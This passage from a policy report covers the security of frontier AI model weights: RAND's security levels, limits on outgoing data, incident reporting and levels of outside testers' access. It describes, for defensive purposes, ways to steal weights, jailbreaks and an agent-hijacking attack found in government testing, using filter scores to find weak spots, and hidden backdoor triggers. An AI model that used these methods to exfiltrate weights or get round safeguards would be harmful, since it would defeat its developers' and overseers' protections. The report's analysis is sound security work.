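Good security takes time as well as money. Bengio and colleagues expect that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years, and rivals will not wait. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models much as regulators certify aircraft, argues that developers skimp on safety because the reward for being first to build valuable general AI is enormous. It cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. Although that case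 involved testing, a launch date puts the same pressure on security.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the $200 million of security also delays a release, costing the developer $300 million in sales to a rival. If the developer acts alone, it loses $500 million. If a rule delays both companies equally, neither takes sales from the other and each pays only the $200 million. Because that is still more than the $50 million each saves in expected losses, both would be tempted to break a voluntary agreement, so someone needs to enforce the rule.

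Competition can sometimes favour safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The firms pay for the chatbot's mistakes, and competition generally led them to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profits. The supplier could still invest too little, because it bargains with each firm over the price and so captures only part of the value its safety work creates.

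Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, and the market handles theft of weights worse than the harm the model covers. A travel agency loses money when its chatbot gives a customer bad advice, so it will pay the supplier something to prevent that, but it loses nothing when spies copy the chatbot's weights. Tsoy also found that minimum safety standards raised investment, although strict ones cut profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. A badly designed security rule could likewise leave only the largest developers in business.

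Developers may also object that a national rule does not bind their foreign rivals. This is a serious problem for most safety rules, but less so for security rules because, as *AI Security Priorities* notes, a successful thief could wipe out years of technological advantage. A country that delays its developers by two months to prevent such a theft may gain more than it loses.

### Secrecy and concentrated power

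The most serious objection to oversight is that it can concentrate power. Governments that treat a technology as a security matter tend to restrict who can see and use it, and whoever applies the restrictions becomes powerful. On 12 June 2026, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In August, the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warned that the American government had shown it could withdraw models from service by decree, which threatens Britain's ability to protect its own networks.

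In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks governments will bring frontier AI under national-security control whatever anyone says. He fears that if the public trusts them blindly, the technology will end up with the intelligence services or with "capricious political appointees". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects to restriction itself, arguing that limiting access to models may make them less safe.

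The danger is real, but some powers carry much more of it than others. An official who decides who may use a model can reward friends and punish critics. An inspector who checks whether a developer's security works, and publishes a summary of the result, has far less opportunity to do either. If a failed inspection can shut a company down, the inspector has more power, and the law would need to provide a right of appeal. Without public oversight, power over these decisions would still be concentrated in a handful of companies and in ministers, who can already issue orders like the one in June.

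### What independence requires

Outside checks are of little use if the person doing them cannot safely report bad news. Developers, ministers and government agencies that want the models for themselves could all put pressure on an institute.

Developers can influence a checker through money, jobs and access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that fees never depend on the findings, and that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. A publicly funded institute doesn't rely on developers for fees, but it can still rely on them for access. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from an event in May 2026, describes outside access to models as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies. If a company can deny an institute access in future, the institute has a reason to be lenient.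 To be independent of developers, it needs to choose what to inspect and to have a legal right of access, or at least terms that the company cannot change halfway through.

Ministers may also want a quick approval for a company that is about to build a data centre, or a damning report on a foreign competitor. An institute can resist this pressure if it publishes its criteria in advance, controls its own budget, can release its findings without permission, and has a head whom the minister cannot dismiss for an unwelcome result. The American institute belongs to the department whose secretary signed the June order.

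Intelligence services and armed forces are the hardest to deal with, because the institute needs their help. They have the threat intelligence and the staff with clearances, but they also want to use powerful models. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and these jobs can conflict. The NSA's EternalBlue tool exploited a Windows flaw that the agency had kept secret for its own operations, which left everyone else's computers vulnerable. An agency that wanted a model for hacking might similarly play down weaknesses in the developer's security if fixing them would delay delivery. An institute should therefore take information from the agencies but reach its own conclusions, and nobody who plans to use a model should decide whether its security is good enough. However, agencies may share less with a body they do not control.

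### Why checking follows more directly than custody

All four arguments support outside checks on developers, but none shows that a government should hold the weights itself. If developers spend too little on security, the remedy is an enforced standard. A government copy would leave the developer's own copy as exposed as before, and the developer needs that copy to serve its customers. Inspectors can check a company's claims by examining how it stores its weights, without taking a copy. Threat intelligence would help the developer, which would still be guarding the weights. Fair competition requires the same rule for every developer, and a government can impose one without holding anyone's weights.

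European law already works roughly this way, with the developer keeping the weights throughout. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to protect those models from theft. The accompanying code of practice calls for simulated attacks, independent testing and safeguards against insiders.

The case for custody also depends on a public body guarding the weights so much better than the developer that the benefit would outweigh the added risk of a second copy. None of the four arguments supports this premise, and the government breaches count against it.

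## Security standards for weights and what happens after a loss

An enforced standard needs some measure of how well a developer guards its weights. The usual measure comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND listed the ways to steal a model, estimated which attackers could use each one, and then worked out what a developer would need to do to stop them.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

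RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and searched for real cases. They identified 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated, cracking a password, or finding a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. Without hacking, a spy can bribe or blackmail an employee, apply for a job at the company, tamper with equipment before it arrives, or pick up the faint signals that computers give off. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. Some of the equipment is cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

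RAND also defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and asked the experts to rate how feasible each method was for each class on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for states. A company that defends itself well against criminals may therefore have done nothing about those eight. Spending more on other defenses does not make up for this, because a thief needs only one method that works.

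The scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about criminals but disagreed about states, which is unsurprising because few of the best state operations become public. RAND thinks this makes its estimates more likely to be too low than too high.

### The five security levels

Each class of attacker has a matching security level (SL). A developer at SL3, for example, can probably stop the third class and the classes below it. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

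| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encryption, access logs, two-step login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; break-in tests by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | A few central copies; restricted software for working with the weights; two people to approve sensitive changes; two independent layers of defence |
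| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

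The step from SL2 to SL3 is important because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, even authorised researchers cannot open the weights file directly. They might instead send text to the model and receive its answer, or work in a sealed room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND suggests that no more than 50 people should have direct access in such a room and no more than 20 should be able to make copies. Some of its experts thought weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

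An independent security layer should hold even if all the others fail. If each layer lets through one attack in ten and their failures are unrelated, two layers let through one in a hundred and four let through one in ten thousand. Real layers often share administrators, chips and suppliers, so more attacks would get through. RAND therefore wants testers to attack each layer separately and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

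RAND offers these lists as a guide and warns against using them as a compliance checklist. The warning matters most at the highest security levels. Some experts thought SL3 would keep out all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A developer that adopts every SL4 measure has good security by ordinary standards, but nobody can be sure that those measures would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

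### Building SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 possible. Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025) described a group of about 40 people who wanted American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026 the technical side alone had 100 people, including engineers from frontier laboratories, and the target date was 2028 or 2029. The group also plans a roadmap to go with its technical standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

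The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The goal is for a laboratory that has made these preparations to be able to switch on full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to.

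The design has two rings. The outer ring is a network with no connection to the internet, though it may link several sites through encrypted lines. The inner ring consists of "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the most sensitive models and every machine that needs direct access to them. An enclave runs only software that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers do most of their work in the outer ring and send requests to the enclave. A hardware limit on the data leaving each enclave is meant to keep the weights in even if every other defence fails.

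Some of these protections do not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and that commercial security designs do not account for physical attacks on the chip. Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into a forbidden one. The group does not know whether private companies can vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help, or whether any long-distance network link can withstand an attack by a leading state. If none can, laboratories would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

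This kind of enclave suits a laboratory that uses its best model internally, especially to automate AI research, which the group treats as the main case, but it suits a public chatbot much less well. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to speed up the work. The proposal is sensible if states are the main worry, but SL5 would be very expensive and inconvenient, and most models do not need it.

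### Where the leading developers stand

Some companies have tied their own policies to RAND's scale or something like it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced protections meant to stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, including limits on data leaving the systems that hold weights. The protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. This puts Anthropic's stated goal at roughly SL3, except that SL3 also requires defence against insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels directly and recommends higher ones for models that could speed up AI research than for models that could help with cyber-attacks.

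These are the companies' own goals. RAND did not grade any developer by name, and no independent body publishes such grades. It is reasonably clear that no developer has reached SL5, because the group writing the SL5 standard does not expect SL5 before 2028. The group's named contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Frontier models are so large that a developer can slow the theft of their weights by limiting how much data can leave its hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out at 10 gigabits a second, a fast but ordinary speed for a data-centre connection, would take about 13 minutes. If the hardware let out only 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy would take 100 days.

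The thief may not need the whole file, though. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to four bits, which halves the size in this example. Many large models also consist of specialised parts, only some of which run for any given word, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 gigabytes a day | At 50 gigabytes a year |
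|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes | 100 days | 20 years |
| All the weights, rounded to four bits | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 50 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of the rounded weights | 125 GB | Under 2 minutes | 12½ days | 2½ years |

The last column shows RAND's suggestion for SL4, which is to let out no more data each year than about 5% of the size of the weights. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file. On that assumption, a daily limit of 10 gigabytes gives a developer ten days to notice a theft.

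Such limits are easy to get wrong, and the quotas in one of RAND's own examples add up to 60 times the example's overall limit. For SL3, RAND suggests keeping the total output of one type of research system below 1% of the weights a year, which is 10 gigabytes for this model. It also suggests giving each researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave the system each year. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but a hacker who took over the account system could use all their quotas at once.

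RAND's experts argued about whether limits like these are practical. They probably are for a model that only a laboratory's own staff use, but a public service sends out far more data. If 100 million people a day each receive 1,000 tokens of text, at about four bytes a token, the service sends out 400 gigabytes a day, 40 times the limit in the example. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the model is much larger than its required output, and that other cases need different controls. One option is to force all answers through simple hardware that can pass on only text. A thief could still try to hide pieces of the weights in what looks like ordinary text, so someone would have to watch for that too.

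A limit on outgoing data also doesn't protect against disk theft. If the disk is encrypted, the thief needs the key, but a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long and could be sent out in a fraction of a second under any limit. The developer therefore has to keep the key inside protected hardware that never releases it. A limit doesn't stop someone from copying the notes and code that explain how to build a similar model, training another model on the original's answers, or breaking in and using the model where it is. Limits may stop working altogether if future models fit the same abilities into much smaller files.

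### When the attacker has an AI model

RAND's five classes assume that a skilled attack needs skilled people, which became harder to justify late in 2026. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built, without human help, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April another model had become the first to complete the institute's earlier simulation, a small and weakly defended network.

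Zero Energy was a more realistic target. The institute's staff consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre while building their harder simulations. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), they designed the network to defend against specific threats, had its security reviewed and planted no way in, so the models had to find one themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

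The conditions favoured the models in three ways. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended at the start. The missing security team is probably the most important. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all its network attack simulations but in only 52% of its tests of evasion, hardly better than the older model's 51%. Irregular also found that the model failed to break into fully hardened targets. A model that can find a way in but often fails tests of evasion is much less dangerous to a company with good monitoring than to one without.

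Because the institute tested the model without its safeguards, the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do with the public version, as Thesis9 points out. But someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards, so the test shows fairly well what a stolen copy could do against an unmonitored network.

At these prices, an attacker can also afford to fail repeatedly. Suppose a well-run security team stops 95% of attempts. An attacker who keeps trying would need 20 attempts on average to succeed, at a total cost of $3,360. The real cost would be higher, because each failure may alert the defenders, who can then fix the weakness it revealed. It would still be tiny compared with the cost of the operations that SL5 is meant to stop, which Thiergart and colleagues liken to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

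A criminal with a good model is still not equal to a state, because the model cannot bribe a technician, walk past a guard, tamper with a shipment of chips, or send a terabyte in a day through a cable that carries only 10 gigabytes. But developers should expect ordinary criminals to use some hacking methods that RAND's experts thought only better-resourced attackers could manage in 2024, so the feasibility scores need redoing. A national institute that already tests models for hacking ability could do this better than almost anyone else, perhaps by running each new model against simulated networks built to SL2, SL3 and SL4. The National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and AI developers are among those with the most to lose.

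### Who writes the rules

In the United States, the standards come mainly from NIST and are voluntary. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor published draft advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models, which included managing the risk of model theft. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July 2026, compares the threats to AI data centres with the protections that existing rules provide. Tomlinson works at CAISI and Guo in NIST's computer security division. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September. The draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

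AI data centres need rules of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that monitoring tools built for office networks may not handle the volume of data moving around an AI cluster. Shutting down a cluster to investigate an alarm also wastes expensive computing time, which gives managers a reason to hesitate. Like the SL5 group, the foundation recommends adapting an existing standard rather than writing a new one.

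The European Union goes further, because the AI Act's duty to protect the most capable models is binding. Companies that sign the code of practice must also state which attackers they intend to stop. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the state's attorney general can seek fines if they break the law. But a company with mediocre security can comply by describing it accurately. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. These will reveal more about how well weights are protected if the auditors test a company's defences instead of only reading its policies.

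### Who has to hear about a theft

A developer that discovers a theft may want to keep it quiet, to protect its reputation or to avoid alerting the thief. The laws differ a good deal on whether they allow this.

| Rule | Must a developer report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone? | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes | The AI Office | Within 5 days of learning of it |
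| California's SB 53 | No, unless it led to death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours to a police or public-safety agency if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not | The state | Within 72 hours |
| US rules for listed companies | Yes, if the theft is important to investors | The public, through a regulatory filing | Within four business days of deciding that it is important |

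The Californian law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only when the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and ran it in secret, the developer would probably have no duty to tell California. By the time someone could connect an injury to the stolen model, it would be too late to prepare for its misuse.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was better on this point because it covered theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, even if no harm had happened yet. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's, so a theft that has not yet caused harm probably falls outside it too. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is an improvement on California's 15 days, but it does not help if such thefts do not have to be reported.

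The European code has the best rule because it classifies the exfiltration of weights as a serious security breach even if no one is hurt. But its five-day deadline applies only to companies that sign the code. The AI Act itself requires other providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which leaves more room for argument. The American rule for listed companies covers Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but it exists to protect investors. A public filing is also a strange way to tell a government about a national security emergency, and the attorney general can allow a company to delay the filing on national security grounds.

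Filling the gap would not be difficult. A law could require developers to report any confirmed or strongly suspected theft of a frontier model's weights within a day or two, in confidence, to an agency that can act on it. Of the three institutes described earlier, only the AI Office currently receives such reports by law; AISI and CAISI do not.

### What happens after a theft

Governments seem to have done little public planning for the loss of model weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an American developer builds a model it considers too dangerous to use and stops work for several months to develop safeguards. A foreign state, probably helped by an insider, steals the weights and uses the model to build more powerful ones. For another scenario, in which a developer loses control of its own model, the paper sets out what the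 government should do in the first 48 hours. For the theft, it goes straight from detection to prevention, because Wasil and colleagues think a government has few options once the weights are stolen.

Preventing theft matters more, but a good response could still reduce the harm considerably. A thief needs time to get the model running, learn what it can do and put it to use. Just holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model for many users takes far more. Defenders can use that time if they know about the theft.

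Detecting a theft of weights is mainly the developer's job. RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use and setting an alarm to go off if anyone opens it, although many of its experts doubted that such traps work. Limits on outgoing data help more, by slowing the copying. If an alarm takes an hour to reach the right person, it comes too late to stop a 13-minute copy but early enough to stop one that takes 100 days. Co-workers can also spot warning signs. RAND cites an American defence study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Wasil and colleagues put more hope in intelligence agencies, which might overhear a foreign state planning the theft and prevent it.

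An institute cannot monitor a developer's network, and probably should not. But with the developer's agreement, it could stage a theft of the weights to test whether security systems detect it. RAND includes such staged attempts at SL4.

The developer then has to tell someone in government. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, regular interviews with employees at frontier companies, and inspectors based inside the companies, as at American nuclear power plants. An institute could open a hotline now without a new law, but permanent inspectors would need the companies' consent or legislation. In *AI Security Priorities*, the experts ranked better sharing of incident information as the second most important task in the field, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by foreign states.

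An institute is most useful in the next step, finding out what the thief can now do. The developer still has its own copy, so testers can examine the same model that was taken. If the institute has already tested it with the safeguards off, as AISI has with the two Astra models, ministers could have a first answer the same day. They would also want to know whether the thief took everything needed to run the model, and whether the copy was complete. If only part of the weights got out, the developer could delete the rest from a test copy so the institute could test how well the remainder works. The theft of an unfinished or unreleased model would be harder to assess because the institute might never have seen it, and developers keep their most capable models in-house for a while before release. AISI and CAISI can do this work now, but only if the developer lets them.

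Whom to warn depends on what the stolen model can do. If it is good at hacking, the companies that run power grids, hospitals and widely used software need a warning. The most helpful warning would come with repairs. The developer could run its own copy of the model on important software, find the weaknesses the thief is likely to find, and give the owners a few days to fix them. National cyber agencies already have the contacts and authority to send such warnings, so an institute should supply the technical content and leave the rest to them. Timing is difficult because a public announcement would reveal to the thief that the developer knows about the theft. Privately warning a few hundred organisations would reduce that risk at first, but the warnings would probably leak before long.

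Police and intelligence agencies are responsible for catching the thief, but an institute could help with the more technical problem of finding the model. If someone publishes weights that look like the stolen ones, testers can compare the two sets directly. Models trained separately will have quite different weights, even if they give similar answers, whereas a stolen copy will match almost exactly unless the thief has retrained it heavily. The same comparison would distinguish theft from distillation, since a distilled model has weights of its own. If the thief offers the model only through an online service, testers have to compare its answers to many unusual questions with the original's, which gives weaker evidence. If a spy agency runs the model privately, testers may have nothing to compare.

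Before any theft happens, an institute could agree with each developer on whom to call, which tests to run first and how to send a copy or a set of test questions securely. It could then rehearse the plan with the cyber agency and the police, which would need no new technology or law. Wasil and colleagues recommend such drills and also recommend deciding in advance what would trigger an emergency response. The experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked response plans third among all their proposals for value relative to effort, though some of the people who wrote up that ranking work for Irregular, which sells security testing and might gain from more of it.

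## Testing a closed model without taking its weights

An institute can learn most of what it needs to know about a closed model while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Its staff send the model questions and tasks over a network connection, much as a customer would. The developer can make the test more revealing by switching off filters, explaining how its safeguards work, or letting the testers see some of the model's internal calculations. But the testers could leak or misuse whatever the developer shares.

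### From agreement to the end of access

A test begins with a voluntary agreement. The American institute signed its first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, and NIST said it would work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across government may take part. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute depends on developers' goodwill. It did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

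The developer then gives the testers credentials, usually accounts or digital keys, which may give access to a version of the model that no customer can buy. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that, as a trusted partner, the institute can switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. A tester's key would therefore be much more useful to a thief than an ordinary customer's.

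Next, the institute prepares somewhere to run the test. A chemistry quiz needs little more than a list of questions, but a hacking test needs a simulated network to attack and an isolated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from which the model can work. Typically, the developer's servers run the model, and the institute's machines carry out its commands. The developer therefore has to stop the testers from taking more than they should, and the institute has to stop the model from doing damage.

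The results go to the developer and often to officials elsewhere in government. In the United States, the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback on CAISI's evaluations. If the test finds a flaw in the safeguards, the developer needs to know before launch to fix it in time.

When testing ends, the developer should close the testers' accounts. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for ending access. The institute will still have its notes, though, and a file describing how to defeat a model's safeguards is dangerous until the developer has fixed every weakness it lists.

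### What developers have shared with AISI and CAISI

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse that May. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and "helpful-only" models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. It also let them read the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. On request, it switched off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could attack one part of the defences at a time.

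The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, repairing its enforcement system and retraining some of its filters. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards that works for many forbidden requests. They also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing. These results are encouraging for OpenAI's service but not for a stolen copy of the model, because a thief would have no account for OpenAI to ban.

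CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

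Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similarly deep access. Anthropic gave the institutes versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. It also gave them the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on what the model should refuse. During the most important phases, the teams were in touch every day.

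The testers could also see the scores Anthropic's filters gave to each exchange. A tester who sees the score fall from 0.95 to 0.70 after a change of wording knows that the filter has a weakness nearby, while one who sees only that the request was blocked learns very little. One attack the institutes found led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

Both companies had an interest in appearing cooperative, but the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that they gave the institute in-depth access, including access to non-public tools and details of safeguards. Neither company mentions giving an institute its weights or letting one fine-tune its models.

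These collaborations were unusually long, and many pre-release tests are much shorter. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, though that number doesn't show how thorough each one was. NIST says that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

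### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, based on how much of the model testers can reach, how much the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, and the levels are an attempt to do so.

| Level | What the testers get | Questions they can answer | Questions that remain open |
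|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | The model's answers and written reasoning; versions without refusals or filters; basic information about training and safeguards | Can the model help with a cyber-attack or a biological weapon? Do its filters stop common tricks? | Does it have a hidden trigger? How much more dangerous could further training make it? |
| AL2 (grey-box) | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, the probability of each token and the filters' responses; a fuller account of the developer's own tests | What could someone do with the model after retraining it? How likely is a rare but dangerous answer? | Is the model hiding something that retraining does not bring out? |
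| AL3 (white-box) | All of AL2, plus the calculations inside the model and direct access to the filters; detailed information about training data and internal tests | Do the internals suggest that the model is underperforming on purpose, or has abilities its answers do not reveal? | Is there a danger that the testers have not thought to look for? |

Token probabilities are useful because dangerous behaviour may be rare. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. Testers who can only ask questions would need about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.95. They would need about 100,000 tries to estimate its frequency to within roughly 10%. Testers who can see the probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This method is less helpful when a dangerous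 answer could be worded in thousands of ways, because testers would have to add up the chances of every wording.

At AL3, testers can see the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, and its gradients, which measure how much the result would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. They can use these to search systematically for weaknesses or look for a pattern that appears when the model is lying. Researchers have done this with open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model.

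Real arrangements do not fit neatly into one level. The test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was shorter than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues set as the minimum for AL1, the lowest level, but the filter scores that Anthropic shared belong to AL2. A report that gives only a model's test results leaves out what access the testers had and for how long. A reassuring result after four days with the public version means much less than the same result after two months of fine-tuning.

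Descriptions of AL3 also differ on whether testers get the weights. Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels and describe AL3 as including full access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers could do much of the AL3 work through an interface, with the weights still on the developer's servers. For anyone worried about diversion, the most important detail is whether testers receive the weights, and an agreement that promises "white-box access" should specify this.

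Even AL3 reveals little about how well the developer guards its weights. It includes the developer's rules on which employees can access sensitive systems, but someone would have to inspect those systems to find out whether the rules work.

### Whether answers alone are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who see only a model's answers cannot audit it rigorously. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and their assumptions influence which ones they try. They may also misunderstand why the model gave an answer, because they do not know how it works inside.

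Hidden triggers are the clearest example of why testers benefit from access to a model's internals. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever it reads a particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 300 billion years. Testers with access to the internals may still miss the trigger, but they have better ways to search for it than guessing.

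*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. Such testing works on any kind of model, examines the behaviour that users will encounter, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than this minimum, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

The stronger reply to Casper and colleagues is that giving testers more access creates security risks. Carlini and colleagues showed in their work on extracting weights that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Access to activations and gradients makes reverse engineering easier still. Charnock and colleagues add that a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyber-attack. A tester who works for several companies may also accidentally carry one company's methods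 to another, and a national institute tests models for nearly all the companies.

These are good reasons to control deeper access, but not to refuse it. A developer can limit the number of queries, log them, and run the sensitive calculations itself. It also makes sense to match the access to the question. Testers need only the model's answers to check whether a filter stops common jailbreaks, but they need to fine-tune the model to find out what a thief could do with stolen weights, because a thief could fine-tune it too. Testers limited to AL1 would see less of the model's potential than a thief would. AL2 is therefore a sensible minimum for any model that would be seriously dangerous if stolen, and Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer it today. AL3 is worth the extra risk mainly when testers suspect that a model is hiding something.

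### Matching access to risk

The framework that Hurel and colleagues published through RUSI in May 2026 is the most detailed public attempt to work out what could go wrong when outsiders test a closed model. They list seven categories of security risk and treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of any of them. They then use a matrix to rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, and a low one means the access helps only indirectly.

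The summary lists six types of access and the main text lists seven. The matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from test results. The three types of access most relevant to an institute are asking the model questions, reading its internals and changing it.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Asking questions | Reading internals | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights or distils the model | Medium | High | Medium |
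| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Someone plants a backdoor or alters the safety controls | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | Low | High | Medium |
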